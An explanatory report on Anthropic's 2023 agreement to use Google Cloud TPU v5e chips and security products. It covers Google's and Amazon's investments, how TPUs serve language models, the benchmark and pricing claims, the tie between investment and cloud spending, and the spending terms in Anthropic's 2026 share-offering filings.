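# Anthropic's November 2023 agreement with Google Cloud on TPU v5e chips

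## The companies and the deals that led to the agreement

On 8 November 2023 Google Cloud, the part of Google that rents out computing, announced that the AI company Anthropic was putting its Claude language models on a new Google chip, the TPU v5e, and had adopted a set of Google's security products. Twelve days before the announcement, the press reported that Google would invest up to $2 billion in Anthropic. About six weeks before the announcement, Amazon, which competes with Google in cloud computing, promised Anthropic up to $4 billion and became its main cloud provider. Google's announcement mentioned neither deal. Public information about the terms comes from reporters and their anonymous sources, from competition authorities in Britain and the United States, and from the papers Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public.

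### Anthropic and Google

Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in December 2020, as Confino recounted in *What is Anthropic?* (2023). He had been vice president of research, and she vice president of safety and policy. They started Anthropic with five co-founders the next month. Its main product is Claude, a large language model, which is a program that learns to write by processing vast amounts of text. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must therefore balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects and with its stated public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

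Google is Anthropic's supplier, investor and competitor. The UK Competition and Markets Authority looked into the relationship in 2024, and its *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) covers all three roles. Google rents computing to Anthropic, owns non-voting shares in it, and has lent it money that can convert into more of those shares. Google also develops its own language models. Its chatbot in November 2023 was Bard, and on 6 December it launched the Gemini models that compete with Claude today. As Anthropic grows, it pays Google Cloud more and makes Google's stake worth more, but it also draws users away from Google's chatbot. When Google promised another $10 billion in April 2026, with $30 billion to follow if Anthropic met performance targets, Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026) still described the companies as both partners and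 rivals.

### Compute, and why Anthropic rents it

AI developers need computing capacity, or compute, for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model each time a user asks it something. Much of the work in both is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. A Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, is a chip that Google designs for this kind of arithmetic. Google introduced the first TPU in 2016, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google expands Anthropic partnership after Microsoft and Oracle detail AI collaboration* (2023).

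A model like Claude needs many chips. A young company that wanted to own them all would have to pay for the chips, buildings and power connections well before it earned much from customers. Renting spreads those costs over time. Developers who want TPUs have another reason to rent, because Google rents them out through its own cloud, and so they become Google Cloud customers. Amazon and Google both rent out Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs).

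In October 2023, Anthropic ran mainly on its own servers and capacity rented from Google Cloud, according to an unnamed person familiar with its operations cited in Bloomberg's *Google to Invest $2 Billion in AI Startup Anthropic, WSJ Says* (2023).

### From customer to part-owner, 2021 to May 2023

Anthropic was founded in 2021 and began using Google Cloud that year. According to Amazon, Anthropic also became a customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS) in 2021.

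Google became a shareholder in Anthropic in late 2022, when it paid about $300 million for roughly 10% of the company. The press did not learn of the purchase until February 2023. The timing fits with the signing of the first version of a side letter between the two companies, which took place in October 2022 according to the CMA's decision. The side letter is a private agreement that gives Google certain rights in relation to Anthropic.

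On 3 February 2023 Google Cloud announced that Anthropic had picked it as "preferred cloud provider" and that it intended to build large clusters of TPUs and GPUs for Anthropic to train and run its systems. Anthropic (2023) added in a post the same day that the two companies would develop AI computing systems together. Neither text mentioned that Google had bought a stake in Anthropic. The *Financial Times* reported the purchase, and Mollman repeated its figures in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger* (2023) the next day. Mollman treated the shares and the cloud partnership as a single new deal, but Confino and the trade publication Data Center Dynamics both later dated the share purchase to the end of 2022, before the cloud announcement.

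Mollman also cited a valuation of roughly $5 billion from the *New York Times*, but $300 million for a tenth of the company implies a value of $3 billion. The higher figure probably belongs to Anthropic's next funding round, in May 2023, for which Confino gives a valuation of nearly $5 billion.

Sources disagree on how much Google had invested in Anthropic before October 2023. Articles about Google's first investment give $300 million, while Bloomberg's October story and the *Wall Street Journal* give $550 million. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) takes its figure from the *Journal*. In May 2023 Anthropic announced that it had raised $450 million in a round led by the venture capital firm Spark Capital, with Google participating. That round may explain the difference, since a $250 million investment by Google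 would account for all of it.

The $550 million may combine $300 million invested in 2022 with $250 million that Google contributed to a funding round in 2023, but no source confirms this. Another investor led that round, so it would be unusual, though possible, for Google to have supplied more than half of it. Bloomberg and the *Journal* also place the whole $550 million in 2023, although $300 million of it should date from 2022. Perhaps the reporters dated the first purchase to the month it became public. Alternatively, the $300 million and the $550 million were separate, and Google had invested $850 million. The FTC staff's total for publicly reported investment is $2.55 billion, or $2 billion plus $550 million, so they did not count the $300 million separately. But they were also relying on press reports. The CMA, which saw the actual figures, describes "a series of acquisitions" of shares,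 so Google made more than one purchase, but the CMA removed the amounts from its published decision.

### Amazon's terms of September 2023

On 25 September 2023 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake. Only $1.25 billion of that was firm at the time. Amazon invested this first sum through a loan that could convert into shares, and it had an option, expiring in the first quarter of 2024, to invest another $2.75 billion.

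The commercial terms were much more specific than anything Google has published about its own arrangement:

- AWS became Anthropic's "primary cloud provider for mission critical workloads", including safety research and the development of future models, and Anthropic planned to run the majority of its workloads there.
- Anthropic would build, train and deploy its future models on two chips of Amazon's own design, Trainium (mainly for training) and Inferentia (mainly for inference), and would help Amazon develop later versions.
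- Anthropic made a long-term commitment to offer its models through Bedrock, the AWS service that gives customers access to models from several developers. AWS customers would get early access to some features for customising them.

The Amazon deal left room for Google to remain a large supplier. The terms "primary" and "majority" allow for a second supplier, and Anthropic wrote in *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* that it would use the Amazon chips "in addition to existing solutions" for training and deployment. Those solutions included Google's cloud. Amazon's account left out this qualification, so read alone, it seems to mark the end of Google's position as preferred provider.

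Google's reaction to Anthropic's deal with Amazon is known only from anonymous sources. Bloomberg reported that Google had known over the summer that Anthropic was looking for money and had been reluctant to commit a sum like Amazon's. Three people said that the details of Anthropic's turn to AWS surprised some inside Google. Anthropic planned to move most of its workloads to Amazon, but in late October, a month after the Amazon announcement, Bloomberg's source described it as still running mainly on its own servers and Google's. The CMA later obtained the split of Anthropic's 2023 compute between the two clouds but removed the percentages from its public text. AWS kept the title of primary cloud provider, and according to Amazon, Anthropic also named it primary training partner in November 2024.

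### Google's new investment and the November announcement

On Friday 27 October 2023, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in Anthropic. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the investment to Reuters the same day, saying that Google would invest $500 million at once and $1.5 billion over time (Hu, *Google agrees to invest up to $2 billion in OpenAI rival Anthropic*, 2023). Google declined to comment, so the amounts rest on Anthropic's statement, though most of what is known about these deals has weaker support. Bloomberg, citing one unnamed person, reported that Google and Anthropic had signed a large cloud contract before the investment.

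On 1 and 2 November, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where senior people from both companies joined officials and researchers to discuss the risks of the most advanced models. The press release on the TPU v5e came out on 8 November.

Much of that release describes things Anthropic already used. Anthropic had built one of the industry's largest clusters on Google Kubernetes Engine, which is software for managing programs spread across many machines. It kept its transaction records in Google's AlloyDB database and analysed data with another Google database, BigQuery. The new items, according to the release, were the use of three security products and the use of TPU v5e chips for inference. The release is inconsistent about whether Anthropic had started using the chips. Near the top, Google writes that Anthropic "will leverage" them, but further down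 it writes that Anthropic is already among the first companies to deploy them at scale. Dario Amodei confirmed that they were already in use when he said in Bloomberg's *AI Startup Anthropic to Use Google Chips in Expanded Partnership* (2023) that the TPUs' efficiency gains were "starting to show".

The November release does not give the price, the number of chips or the duration of the agreement, or say whether Anthropic may buy from other suppliers. It also does not mention that Google already owned a stake in Anthropic and had just agreed to invest up to $2 billion more. Google Cloud's February release had left out Google's stake too. Google has not explained the omission. Amazon, by contrast, had announced its investment, the chips and the cloud commitment in a single document in September.

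One person told Bloomberg that Anthropic had agreed to spend more than $3 billion on Google's cloud over four years. Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic would not be exclusive to any provider. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said Anthropic's work with AWS did not bother him, since large companies like to use several clouds. The CMA later confirmed that the supply of compute was non-exclusive. Neither Bloomberg nor the CMA gives the number of chips.

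Google and Anthropic also probably did not sign anything on 8 November. Google announced "an expansion of its partnership", which could mean a new contract but does not have to. If Bloomberg's October source was right, the main cloud contract already existed, and the release most likely publicised what Anthropic was doing under it.

### The passage on safety standards

The release's subtitle refers to "important new collaborations on AI safety standards". According to the passage on that theme, both companies had attended the Bletchley Park summit, and each had its own collaboration with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry initiative to develop better safety measures. Both were also working with MLCommons, a non-profit group that produces independent data about AI systems.

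Nothing in the passage obliges either company to do something it could otherwise have left undone. The summit was over. Google describes the companies' work with the Forum as "respective", so each was doing it separately, and writes of building on that work, so it had already begun. The work with MLCommons is the most likely to be new, because the release gives no starting date for it. But each company does that work with a third party, and Google names no standard that either would adopt, no test that either would run and no date. The opening sentence describes the partners as "committing to the highest standards of AI security and safety" but doesn't say whose standards these are. The security part of that phrase has some content, because Anthropic was now using Google's security products, but the safety part has none.

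Lists of this kind seem to be customary in such announcements. Amazon included a longer one in its September release, with six organisations and a set of voluntary commitments made at the White House, and called its commitments a continuation of existing work. Anthropic went a step further than Google's text in its account of the Amazon deal, writing that the agreement itself commits Amazon to encourage and apply good safety practice on Bedrock. That commitment is vague and hard for outsiders to enforce, but it identifies the company responsible and the product covered.

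Nothing in the CMA's published text points to a safety commitment between Google and Anthropic. The CMA, which read their contracts, lists the core elements of the partnership as share purchases, convertible loans, compute, distribution of Claude through Google's cloud, and rights for Google to be consulted. The companies may have agreed on safety terms in private. The CMA was studying competition and had little reason to look for such terms, and it blacked out parts of the side letter, so their absence from the list is weak evidence that they don't exist.

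## The TPU v5e chips and the security services

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that the developer sets through training and stores in large tables called matrices. To process text, a computer turns it into numbers and multiplies them by one matrix after another. A TPU does little besides this multiplication. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes the chip as a core for multiplying matrices attached to a stack of fast memory.

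The core contains grids of 128 by 128 small multipliers. The chip first copies a block of weights from memory into a grid, so that each multiplier holds one weight. The numbers that represent the text then flow through the grid. Each multiplier multiplies the number passing through it by its own weight, adds the sum arriving from the multiplier above and passes the total to the one below. The partial sums don't have to go back to memory between steps, which saves time because memory is slow compared with the multipliers.

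A v5e chip can do 197 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers but can read only about 800 billion bytes a second. Each 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition per token (a word or piece of a word). The chip therefore has to use each weight on about 240 tokens per read to keep its multipliers busy. This is why companies that run language models process many users' requests together in batches.

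The figures below come from Google Cloud's *TPU v5e* and Google Cloud's *TPU v4*, the documentation for the two chips.

| | TPU v5e | TPU v4 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 16-bit numbers (operations per second) | 197 trillion | 275 trillion |
| Peak speed, 8-bit integers (operations per second) | 393 trillion | 275 trillion |
| Memory per chip | 16 GB | 32 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 800 GB per second | 1,200 GB per second |
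| Chips in a full pod | 256 | 4,096 |

The v5e is below the v4 in every listed specification except 8-bit speed. Its balance of arithmetic to memory speed is about the same as the v4's, so Google did not redesign that balance for inference, but the chip suited inference in other ways. Training a large model can take thousands of chips working in step, which makes a big pod useful. Running a finished model takes only enough chips to hold the weights and answer quickly, and the operator can add more such groups as traffic grows. Google rents out the v5e for serving in groups of one, four or eight chips on a single host computer. Many developers also shrink their weights to 8 bits for inference, which halves the data to read. The v5e doubles its arithmetic speed at that size, while the v4 gains nothing.

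The v5e ran Claude and one of its competitors, Google's chatbot Bard. In AIPressRoom's *Cloud TPU v5e is generally available*, a partial repost of Google's launch article, a Bard engineer says the chip handled both training and inference for Bard.

### The path of one request

Anthropic has not published Claude's size or how it splits the model across v5e chips. But Google's engineers have described the general method, and a request to Claude is probably processed in a similar way.

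In *Powering cost-efficient AI inference at scale with Cloud TPU v5e on GKE*, Porter and Wu (2023) built a demonstration on Google Kubernetes Engine, the software that also manages Anthropic's cluster. A load balancer receives the user's request and passes it to one of several servers, each with its own copy of the model and four chips. When traffic rises, the software starts more copies.

The server cuts the prompt into tokens. *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (Pope, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) divides the work that follows into two phases, prefill and decode. During prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens at once. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a slice of every table of weights. Each chip multiplies the incoming numbers by its slice, then the chips exchange their partial results over direct links and add them up. They repeat this for each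 layer of the model. They also store some intermediate results for each token, called the KV cache, so they don't have to calculate them again.

During decode, the chips produce the answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. They have to read all the weights and the cache again for every token, so the speed of the memory determines how fast they produce the answer.

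How To Scale Your Model's *Serving LLaMA 3-70B on TPUs* works through an example with Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. If eight v5e chips serve 32 users at once, each with 8,192 tokens of text, and store everything in 8-bit form, the weights take 70 GB and the caches 42 GB. The eight chips can read those 112 GB in about 17 milliseconds, so each user gets nearly 60 tokens a second and the chips produce about 1,900 in total. A single user would get about 90 tokens a second, but total output would be only a twentieth as high. These are theoretical limits, and the eight chips have just 128 GB of memory, so in practice the job might need sixteen.

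### The benchmark claims

In the November release, Google says the v5e delivers 2.3 times the training performance per dollar and 2.7 times the serving performance per dollar of the previous generation, the v4. Both figures come from MLPerf, a set of speed tests from MLCommons, the non-profit also mentioned in the release's passage on safety. MLCommons defines the tests and publishes the results, but companies run the tests on their own systems. Google was one of 19 organisations that submitted results to the November training round, according to MLCommons (2023).

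The training figure is for GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (weights). Porter and Wu explain that Google got the serving figure by running GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on four v5e chips.

MLCommons verified only the v5e results. Google executives Vahdat and Lohmeyer acknowledge in a footnote to *Enabling next-generation AI workloads* that MLCommons did not verify the v4 results behind the training claim and that performance per dollar is not an MLPerf metric. The serving claim also relies on Google's internal v4 results, according to AIPressRoom's *Efficiency per greenback of GPUs and TPUs for AI inference*, a badly reworded copy of a Google article.

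Google calculated performance per dollar by dividing each chip's throughput by its hourly list price, which was $1.20 for the v5e and $3.22 for the v4. The v5e's performance per dollar was 2.3 times the v4's in training and 2.7 times in serving. Because the v4's price was 2.68 times as high, a v5e chip had about 86% of a v4's throughput in training and about the same throughput in serving. Practically all of the v5e's advantage in serving therefore came from its lower price. If Google had listed the v4 at half the price, the ratios would have been 1.15 for training and 1.35 for serving.

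The 86% is higher than the table of specifications suggests, since the v5e has only 72% of the v4's peak speed on 16-bit numbers. Google probably made up the difference with 8-bit arithmetic. VentureBeat (2023) reported that Google trained with 8-bit floating-point numbers, although Google's documentation lists an 8-bit speed for the v5e only for integers.

The textbook's Llama chapter compares the v5e with Nvidia's H100 at Google Cloud's prices of February 2025. The H100 is five times as fast on 16-bit numbers but costs nine times as much per hour, so a dollar buys about 1.8 times as much arithmetic on the v5e. A customer using the v5e needs more chips for the same job and has to divide the model more finely among them, which adds communication. Arithmetic per dollar is still a sensible measure for a company like Anthropic, which can spread its work over many chips and cares about the total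 bill. But large customers often negotiate discounts, and Anthropic's own ratio depends on prices that neither it nor Google has published.

The serving test is also a poor guide to how well the chip would run Claude. GPT-J is tiny by the standards of 2023, and Google ran it in MLPerf's offline mode, where the system has all the queries from the start and only total throughput counts. Claude's users, by contrast, are waiting for an answer. Outside Google, Patel and Kostovic (2023) wrote in *TPUv5e* that the chip had a "massive cost advantage" for many external customers running models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. It is not publicly known whether Claude was below that size.

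### Multislice and what Anthropic could do with it

Direct links join at most 256 v5e chips, in a 16-by-16 grid called a pod. Training one model on more chips requires sending data between pods over the data centre's general network, which is much slower. Google's Multislice software does this. Before Google offered a preview of it in August 2023, customers could train a model on at most 3,072 TPUs. Google made Multislice generally available on 8 November, the day of the press release about the Anthropic agreement.

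In *Google Cloud demonstrates the world’s largest distributed training job*, Anantharaman (2023) describes how Google joined 199 pods with 50,944 v5e chips. Each pod divided a complete copy of the model among its chips and processed its own share of the training data. The chips inside a pod exchanged data constantly, while the pods only needed to combine their corrections to the weights. This suited the hardware, because the links inside the pods could carry about 58 times as much data as the network between them. Even so, the full cluster reached only about 27% of its theoretical peak on 8-bit numbers. Google ran this as a scaling test with its own models, and Anthropic had no part in it.

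In the Anthropic release, Google writes that Anthropic "can scale" its models to tens of thousands of chips with Multislice, which describes what the product allows. According to the same release, though, Anthropic was using the v5e to serve Claude. It didn't need Multislice for that, since Multislice is training software.

In August, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown said that the v5e with Multislice, along with Google's new Nvidia machines, would bring "price-performance benefits" as Anthropic built its next models (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2023, *Expanding our AI-optimized infrastructure portfolio*). Less than a month later, Anthropic committed to training its future models on Amazon's chips. Brown's remark is evidence of a plan, but nothing in the November release shows that Anthropic had trained a model on v5e chips.

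### The three security services

Google describes each security product in a sentence or less of the release. It says the products protect organisations that deploy Claude on Google Cloud, as well as Anthropic's employees and contractors. It does not mention Claude's weights, although these are probably the most valuable thing Anthropic keeps on Google's machines. Anyone who copied them could run Claude without paying Anthropic or following its restrictions on use.

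Security Command Center monitors Anthropic's Google Cloud environment and reports misconfigurations, such as a storage folder that an engineer has accidentally left open to the internet. If the folder contained model weights, an early warning could prevent their theft. Google describes the product as detecting such mistakes, so Anthropic's staff or another program would still have to correct them.

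Secure Enterprise Browsing protects employees' and contractors' access to company systems, both on computers that Anthropic manages and on ones it doesn't. Unmanaged computers matter because a contractor's own laptop may be poorly protected, and anyone who steals a contractor's login can get into the same systems as the contractor. Secure browsers can usually block known phishing pages and harmful downloads, and some limit what users can copy or upload. Google does not specify which of these functions Anthropic turned on.

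Security teams use software like Chronicle Security Operations to detect and respond to attacks. Such software collects activity records from many systems and searches them for signs of an intruder. Google emphasises Chronicle's automation, which uses information about current attacks and carries out responses the customer has set up. For example, it might lock an account that suddenly starts downloading very large files.

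The products should help most against an outsider who steals a password or finds a badly configured server. They are weaker against an employee who is allowed to handle the weights and copies them during what looks like normal work. Chronicle might detect this, depending on the rules Anthropic wrote. None of the three, as Google describes them, would stop a competitor from asking Claude a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. In the release, Security Command Center also covers only Google Cloud, so any weights on Anthropic's own servers or at Amazon needed other protection.

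The products also leave Anthropic dependent on Google. Google owns the machines, controls the software underneath Anthropic's programs and operates the security services. The chips cannot run Claude unless its weights are in their memory. A dishonest Google administrator, or an intruder who had taken over Google's systems, could therefore work at a level that Anthropic's tools may not monitor. Google mentions no technical barrier against this in the release, such as encryption keys that only Anthropic holds. Anthropic may have had such protections. If not, it was relying on Google's internal controls and on its contract with Google. Every cloud customer has this problem to some degree, but it is more awkward for Anthropic because Google also develops competing models.

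### From v5e to gigawatts

Without a chip count for 2023, the growth in Anthropic's TPU use since then can't be measured. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs, with over a gigawatt of capacity. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. One million chips would be about twenty times as many as Google connected in its 2023 test. Each chip would also need far more power. A gigawatt spread over a million chips is 1,000 watts each, including cooling and other equipment, while a v4 chip alone averaged 170 watts.

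Price remains a large part of the TPU's appeal. When the research firm SemiAnalysis tested Ironwood, a newer TPU, in 2026, the chip did not outperform Nvidia's on raw speed under most conditions. At one setting, 20 tokens a second per user, Ironwood produced about 5% more tokens per chip than Nvidia's B200 but 50% more per dollar. SemiAnalysis calculated the per-dollar figure from its own estimates of hourly cost, not from Google's list prices, which the 2023 claims relied on.

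In April 2026 Anthropic made a further agreement for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, this time with both Google and Broadcom, which helps Google develop its TPUs.

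## How the cloud spending is tied to Google's investment

In the autumn of 2023, Google promised to lend Anthropic $500 million at once and up to $1.5 billion later, through a convertible note. Anthropic promised to spend more than $3 billion on Google Cloud over four years.

Google's promise to invest is better documented than Anthropic's promise to spend on Google Cloud. Anthropic's spokesperson confirmed to Reuters how much Google had agreed to invest, and confirmed to Bloomberg that the loan was a convertible note. The $3 billion figure for cloud spending comes from one unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg in November. In October, an unnamed person said that the cloud contract came before the investment and was larger. The two accounts are consistent, but they may come from the same person.

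### How the note turns into shares

A convertible note is a loan that turns into shares when a stated event occurs. Google's note would convert at Anthropic's next funding round, so the two companies didn't have to agree before then on what Anthropic was worth. That was convenient because investors disagreed about the valuation. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Anthropic had discussed a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion, which some investors found too high. Earlier in the year, its valuation had been about $5 billion.

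Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic has one billion shares and the next round values it at $20 billion before any new money, or $20 a share. Google's first $500 million converts into 25 million shares, which is 2.4% of the enlarged company. If Google has lent the full $2 billion, it gets 100 million shares, or 9.1%. At a valuation of $30 billion, the same $2 billion converts into 67 million shares, or about 6.3%. The example leaves out interest, Amazon's notes and the new investors' own shares.

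Many notes also give the lender a discount or fix the conversion price in advance, which can matter more than any other term in the contract. The price terms of Google's 2023 note are not public, but Amazon's are. According to *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon's notes have a principal of $6.2 billion and convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, at about $3.37 each. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026, which made Amazon's claim worth about $152.8 billion. If the notes had converted at the offering price, Amazon would have received about 75 million shares.

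### What $3 billion could buy

Spending $3 billion evenly over four years comes to $750 million a year. At that rate, Google's first $500 million would cover eight months, and the full $2 billion would cover 32 months. At least $1 billion of the spending therefore had to come from customers or other investors. Anthropic's need for compute was growing, so it probably spent less at first, which would have made the first $500 million last longer than eight months.

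At the list price of $1.20 an hour, renting one v5e chip continuously for a year costs $10,512. So $750 million a year would rent about 71,000 of them, 40% more than Google connected in its record training test that November. The same money would rent about 27,000 of the older v4 chips.

These numbers indicate only scale. The contract covered Google's computing services in general, so some of the money went to other chips, storage and software. Anthropic may also have paid less than the list price. The FTC staff include discounted computing among the main terms of the partnerships they studied. With a 40% discount, for example, $750 million would rent about 119,000 v5e chips.

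### Whether Google required the spending

The *Financial Times* reported, citing three people familiar with the arrangement, that Anthropic had to spend Google's first investment, $300 million paid in late 2022, on computing from Google Cloud. The newspaper also reported that Google's cloud division had made the investment, which makes the condition more plausible because the division would get the money back as sales.

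No one has reported an explicit condition on the 2023 investment. Bloomberg's November article introduced Google's $2 billion with the word "separately", which may mean the two deals were independent or may just be a transition. The order of the contracts is more informative. If Anthropic signed the cloud contract first, it already owed Google the $3 billion, and Google had no need to attach a spending condition to its loan. But Anthropic may have signed because it expected the loan, and Google may have been willing to lend only after Anthropic signed. Google had been reluctant that summer to commit a sum like Amazon's, and a large cloud contract could have changed its mind.

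FTC staff, who had access to documents that the reporters did not, studied three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, Amazon's with Anthropic, and Google's with Anthropic. They found that the partnerships require the AI developers to spend a large part of the cloud provider's investment on that provider's services, which they call circular spending. They warn in a footnote, however, that a given term may not apply to all three.

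The wording of the staff's summary suggests that the finding on circular spending does apply to Google. The staff write "in some cases" about exclusive treatment and about building a partner's models into the cloud provider's own products, but they don't qualify the finding on circular spending in this way. Even so, it might be true of Google only because of the 2022 investment. The staff looked at the whole relationship up to September 2024, and they combined or anonymised much of the information the companies gave them.

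The CMA also read the contracts, but it removed the details of Anthropic's compute commitment from its published decision, so readers can't tell whether Google could have withheld the loan if Anthropic had bought less computing.

Google therefore probably attached a spending condition in 2022. In 2023 the companies probably negotiated the loan and the cloud contract each with the other in mind, but no public evidence shows that one legally depended on the other.

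A formal condition that Anthropic spend Google's $500 million on Google Cloud might not have changed much. If Anthropic was going to spend that much there regardless, it could use Google's money for the cloud bill and spend the same amount of its other money on salaries or Amazon's chips. The condition would matter only if it made Anthropic buy more from Google than it otherwise would have. That was a real possibility in late 2023, since Anthropic had just promised to move most of its work to Amazon.

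### What each side gains when the money comes back

Suppose Google invests $500 million and Anthropic spends all of it on Google Cloud. Google has its cash back and a claim on Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic has used the computing. In effect, Anthropic has exchanged part-ownership of the company for computing.

Now suppose that running those computers costs Google $300 million, an invented figure because Google doesn't publish the real one. Google has then obtained a $500 million investment for $300 million, and loses only the $300 million if Anthropic fails. The FTC staff suggest that cloud providers may use circular spending to limit their potential losses in this way. The saving is real only if the chips would otherwise have been idle. If another customer would have paid $500 million for them, Google has given up $500 million.

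Google also gains a well-known customer for its chips. Google Cloud's Thomas Kurian told Bloomberg that he saw the newest TPUs as a selling point for the cloud business, and a chip is easier to sell when a leading AI developer already uses it.

The main benefit for Anthropic is that it can use computing before it has the revenue to pay for it. It needed this for years. In the first half of 2025, it still spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author. Anthropic had to cover the difference with money from sources other than its customers. Google's investment also leaves Anthropic's other shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

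Investors in Alphabet, Google's parent company, are most at risk of being misled. They may take a rise in cloud sales as a sign of outside demand when Google's own money paid for part of the increase. In 2023, Google's $2 billion could cover at most two-thirds of what Anthropic had promised to spend.

### The terms in the 2026 prospectus

Anthropic's filings for its share offering replaced most of the anonymous sources. Sean (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Google and Anthropic signed their current hosting agreement in March 2026 and amended it through October. The first public filing, on 26 October, gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion in spending with Google. An amended filing on 2 November gave $121.3 billion, and Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that Anthropic kept that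 figure in the final prospectus. The increase probably reflects extra capacity that Anthropic ordered in October.

The commitment runs from April 2026 to July 2033, and Anthropic owes the money "regardless of actual usage". If it spends less than the minimum, it must pay Google the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. For example, if Anthropic bought only $100 billion of computing by July 2033, it would owe Google up to another $21.3 billion without receiving any more computing.

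Anthropic has ordered more TPU capacity for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion. Zinner notes that Google is only one of the providers and that the cost depends partly on how much capacity they deliver. Anthropic left this estimate out of its table of contractual commitments.

Google's side of the bargain also dates from March 2026. According to Zinner, the financing agreement of that month had these main terms:

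- Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares.
- Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion more until December 2030. Access depends on conditions in certain compute agreements with third parties and on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months.
- Google can postpone the part of the money that depends on revenue.
- Google had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares alongside the public offering, and whatever it spent this way would reduce the $20 billion.

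Anthropic says it has exceeded the revenue targets in the past. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the companies blacked out the targets in the public copy of the contract, so outsiders can't check how demanding they are.

None of these conditions, as Zinner describes them, makes Google's investment depend on how much Anthropic spends with Google. Two other suppliers link the two more explicitly. Amazon releases up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones in their contracts. Broadcom, which leases AI equipment to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes in place of rent, and Rijo quotes a clause under which Anthropic can never draw that money in cash. Google's written terms are looser, but Google and Anthropic signed huge purchases of computing and shares in the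 same month, and it is hard to believe that they negotiated the two separately.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected offering price of $70 to $78 a share, and the final price was $83. The shares began trading on 19 November, and Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that it had closed the offering and a private sale of $26.0 billion in non-voting shares to seven companies. Google, one of the seven, used its option in full and paid $10 billion for 120,481,927 shares, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

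*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that this purchase cut the financing Anthropic can still request from Google to $10 billion. Google's total promise therefore stayed the same, but Anthropic benefited by receiving $10 billion immediately, with no conditions left to meet.

| | Autumn 2023 | After the offering of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promised spending with Google | More than $3 billion over four years | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 |
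| Average per year | $750 million | About $16.5 billion |
| Google's financing under the deals of that year | $500 million, with up to $1.5 billion later | $20 billion of shares, with up to $10 billion later |
| Google's financing as a share of the spending | At most 67% | At most 25% |
| Basis for the spending figure | One unnamed person | Anthropic's prospectus |

Anthropic's average yearly spending with Google is about 22 times what it was under the 2023 contract, but Google's new investment could pay for a much smaller share of it than in 2023. Customers can now pay for most of the rest. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, according to Sean, and its minimum spending with Google averages about $4.1 billion a quarter. "Circular spending" therefore described the relationship better in 2023 than it does today.

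Google also has a large paper gain on its investment in Anthropic. Lichtenberg puts its total investment before the offering at about $23 billion, including $10 billion from the March agreement. Of the other $13 billion or so, the FTC staff could find only $2.55 billion in public reports up to January 2025, and Google probably invested most of the rest in 2025 and early 2026. It paid another $10 billion at the offering, bringing its total investment to about $33 billion for shares worth about $147 billion at the offering price. The gain of $114 billion is nearly as large as the total Anthropic must spend with Google by 2033. Google also keeps a fee when customers buy Claude through its cloud.

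### The $40 billion and $200 billion reports

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a Google investment totaling $40 billion. According to Bloomberg, this consisted of $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion and $30 billion tied to performance targets. The prospectus gives a total of up to $30 billion, made up of $10 billion of shares and up to $20 billion of further financing. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, also found the $20 billion figure in the prospectus. Google's option at the offering doesn't explain the $10 billion difference, because it counted towards the $20 billion.

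Rijo, working from the contracts attached to the filing, writes that Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets. That matches the April announcement, so the companies may have agreed on $30 billion in the spring and reduced it later. Rijo's figure may instead include the $10 billion of shares Google had already bought. Neither explanation has any direct support.

In May the technology publication The Information reported, citing one person, that Anthropic had committed to spend $200 billion with Google over five years. Reuters' *Anthropic commits to $200B Google cloud deal with chip capacity* (2026) repeated the claim and added that this would be more than 40% of the revenue backlog Google had just disclosed, meaning contracted sales it has not yet delivered. The commitment would average $40 billion a year, well over twice the average in the prospectus. Zinner concludes that the filing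 neither confirms nor corrects the report, because the two figures may cover different agreements.

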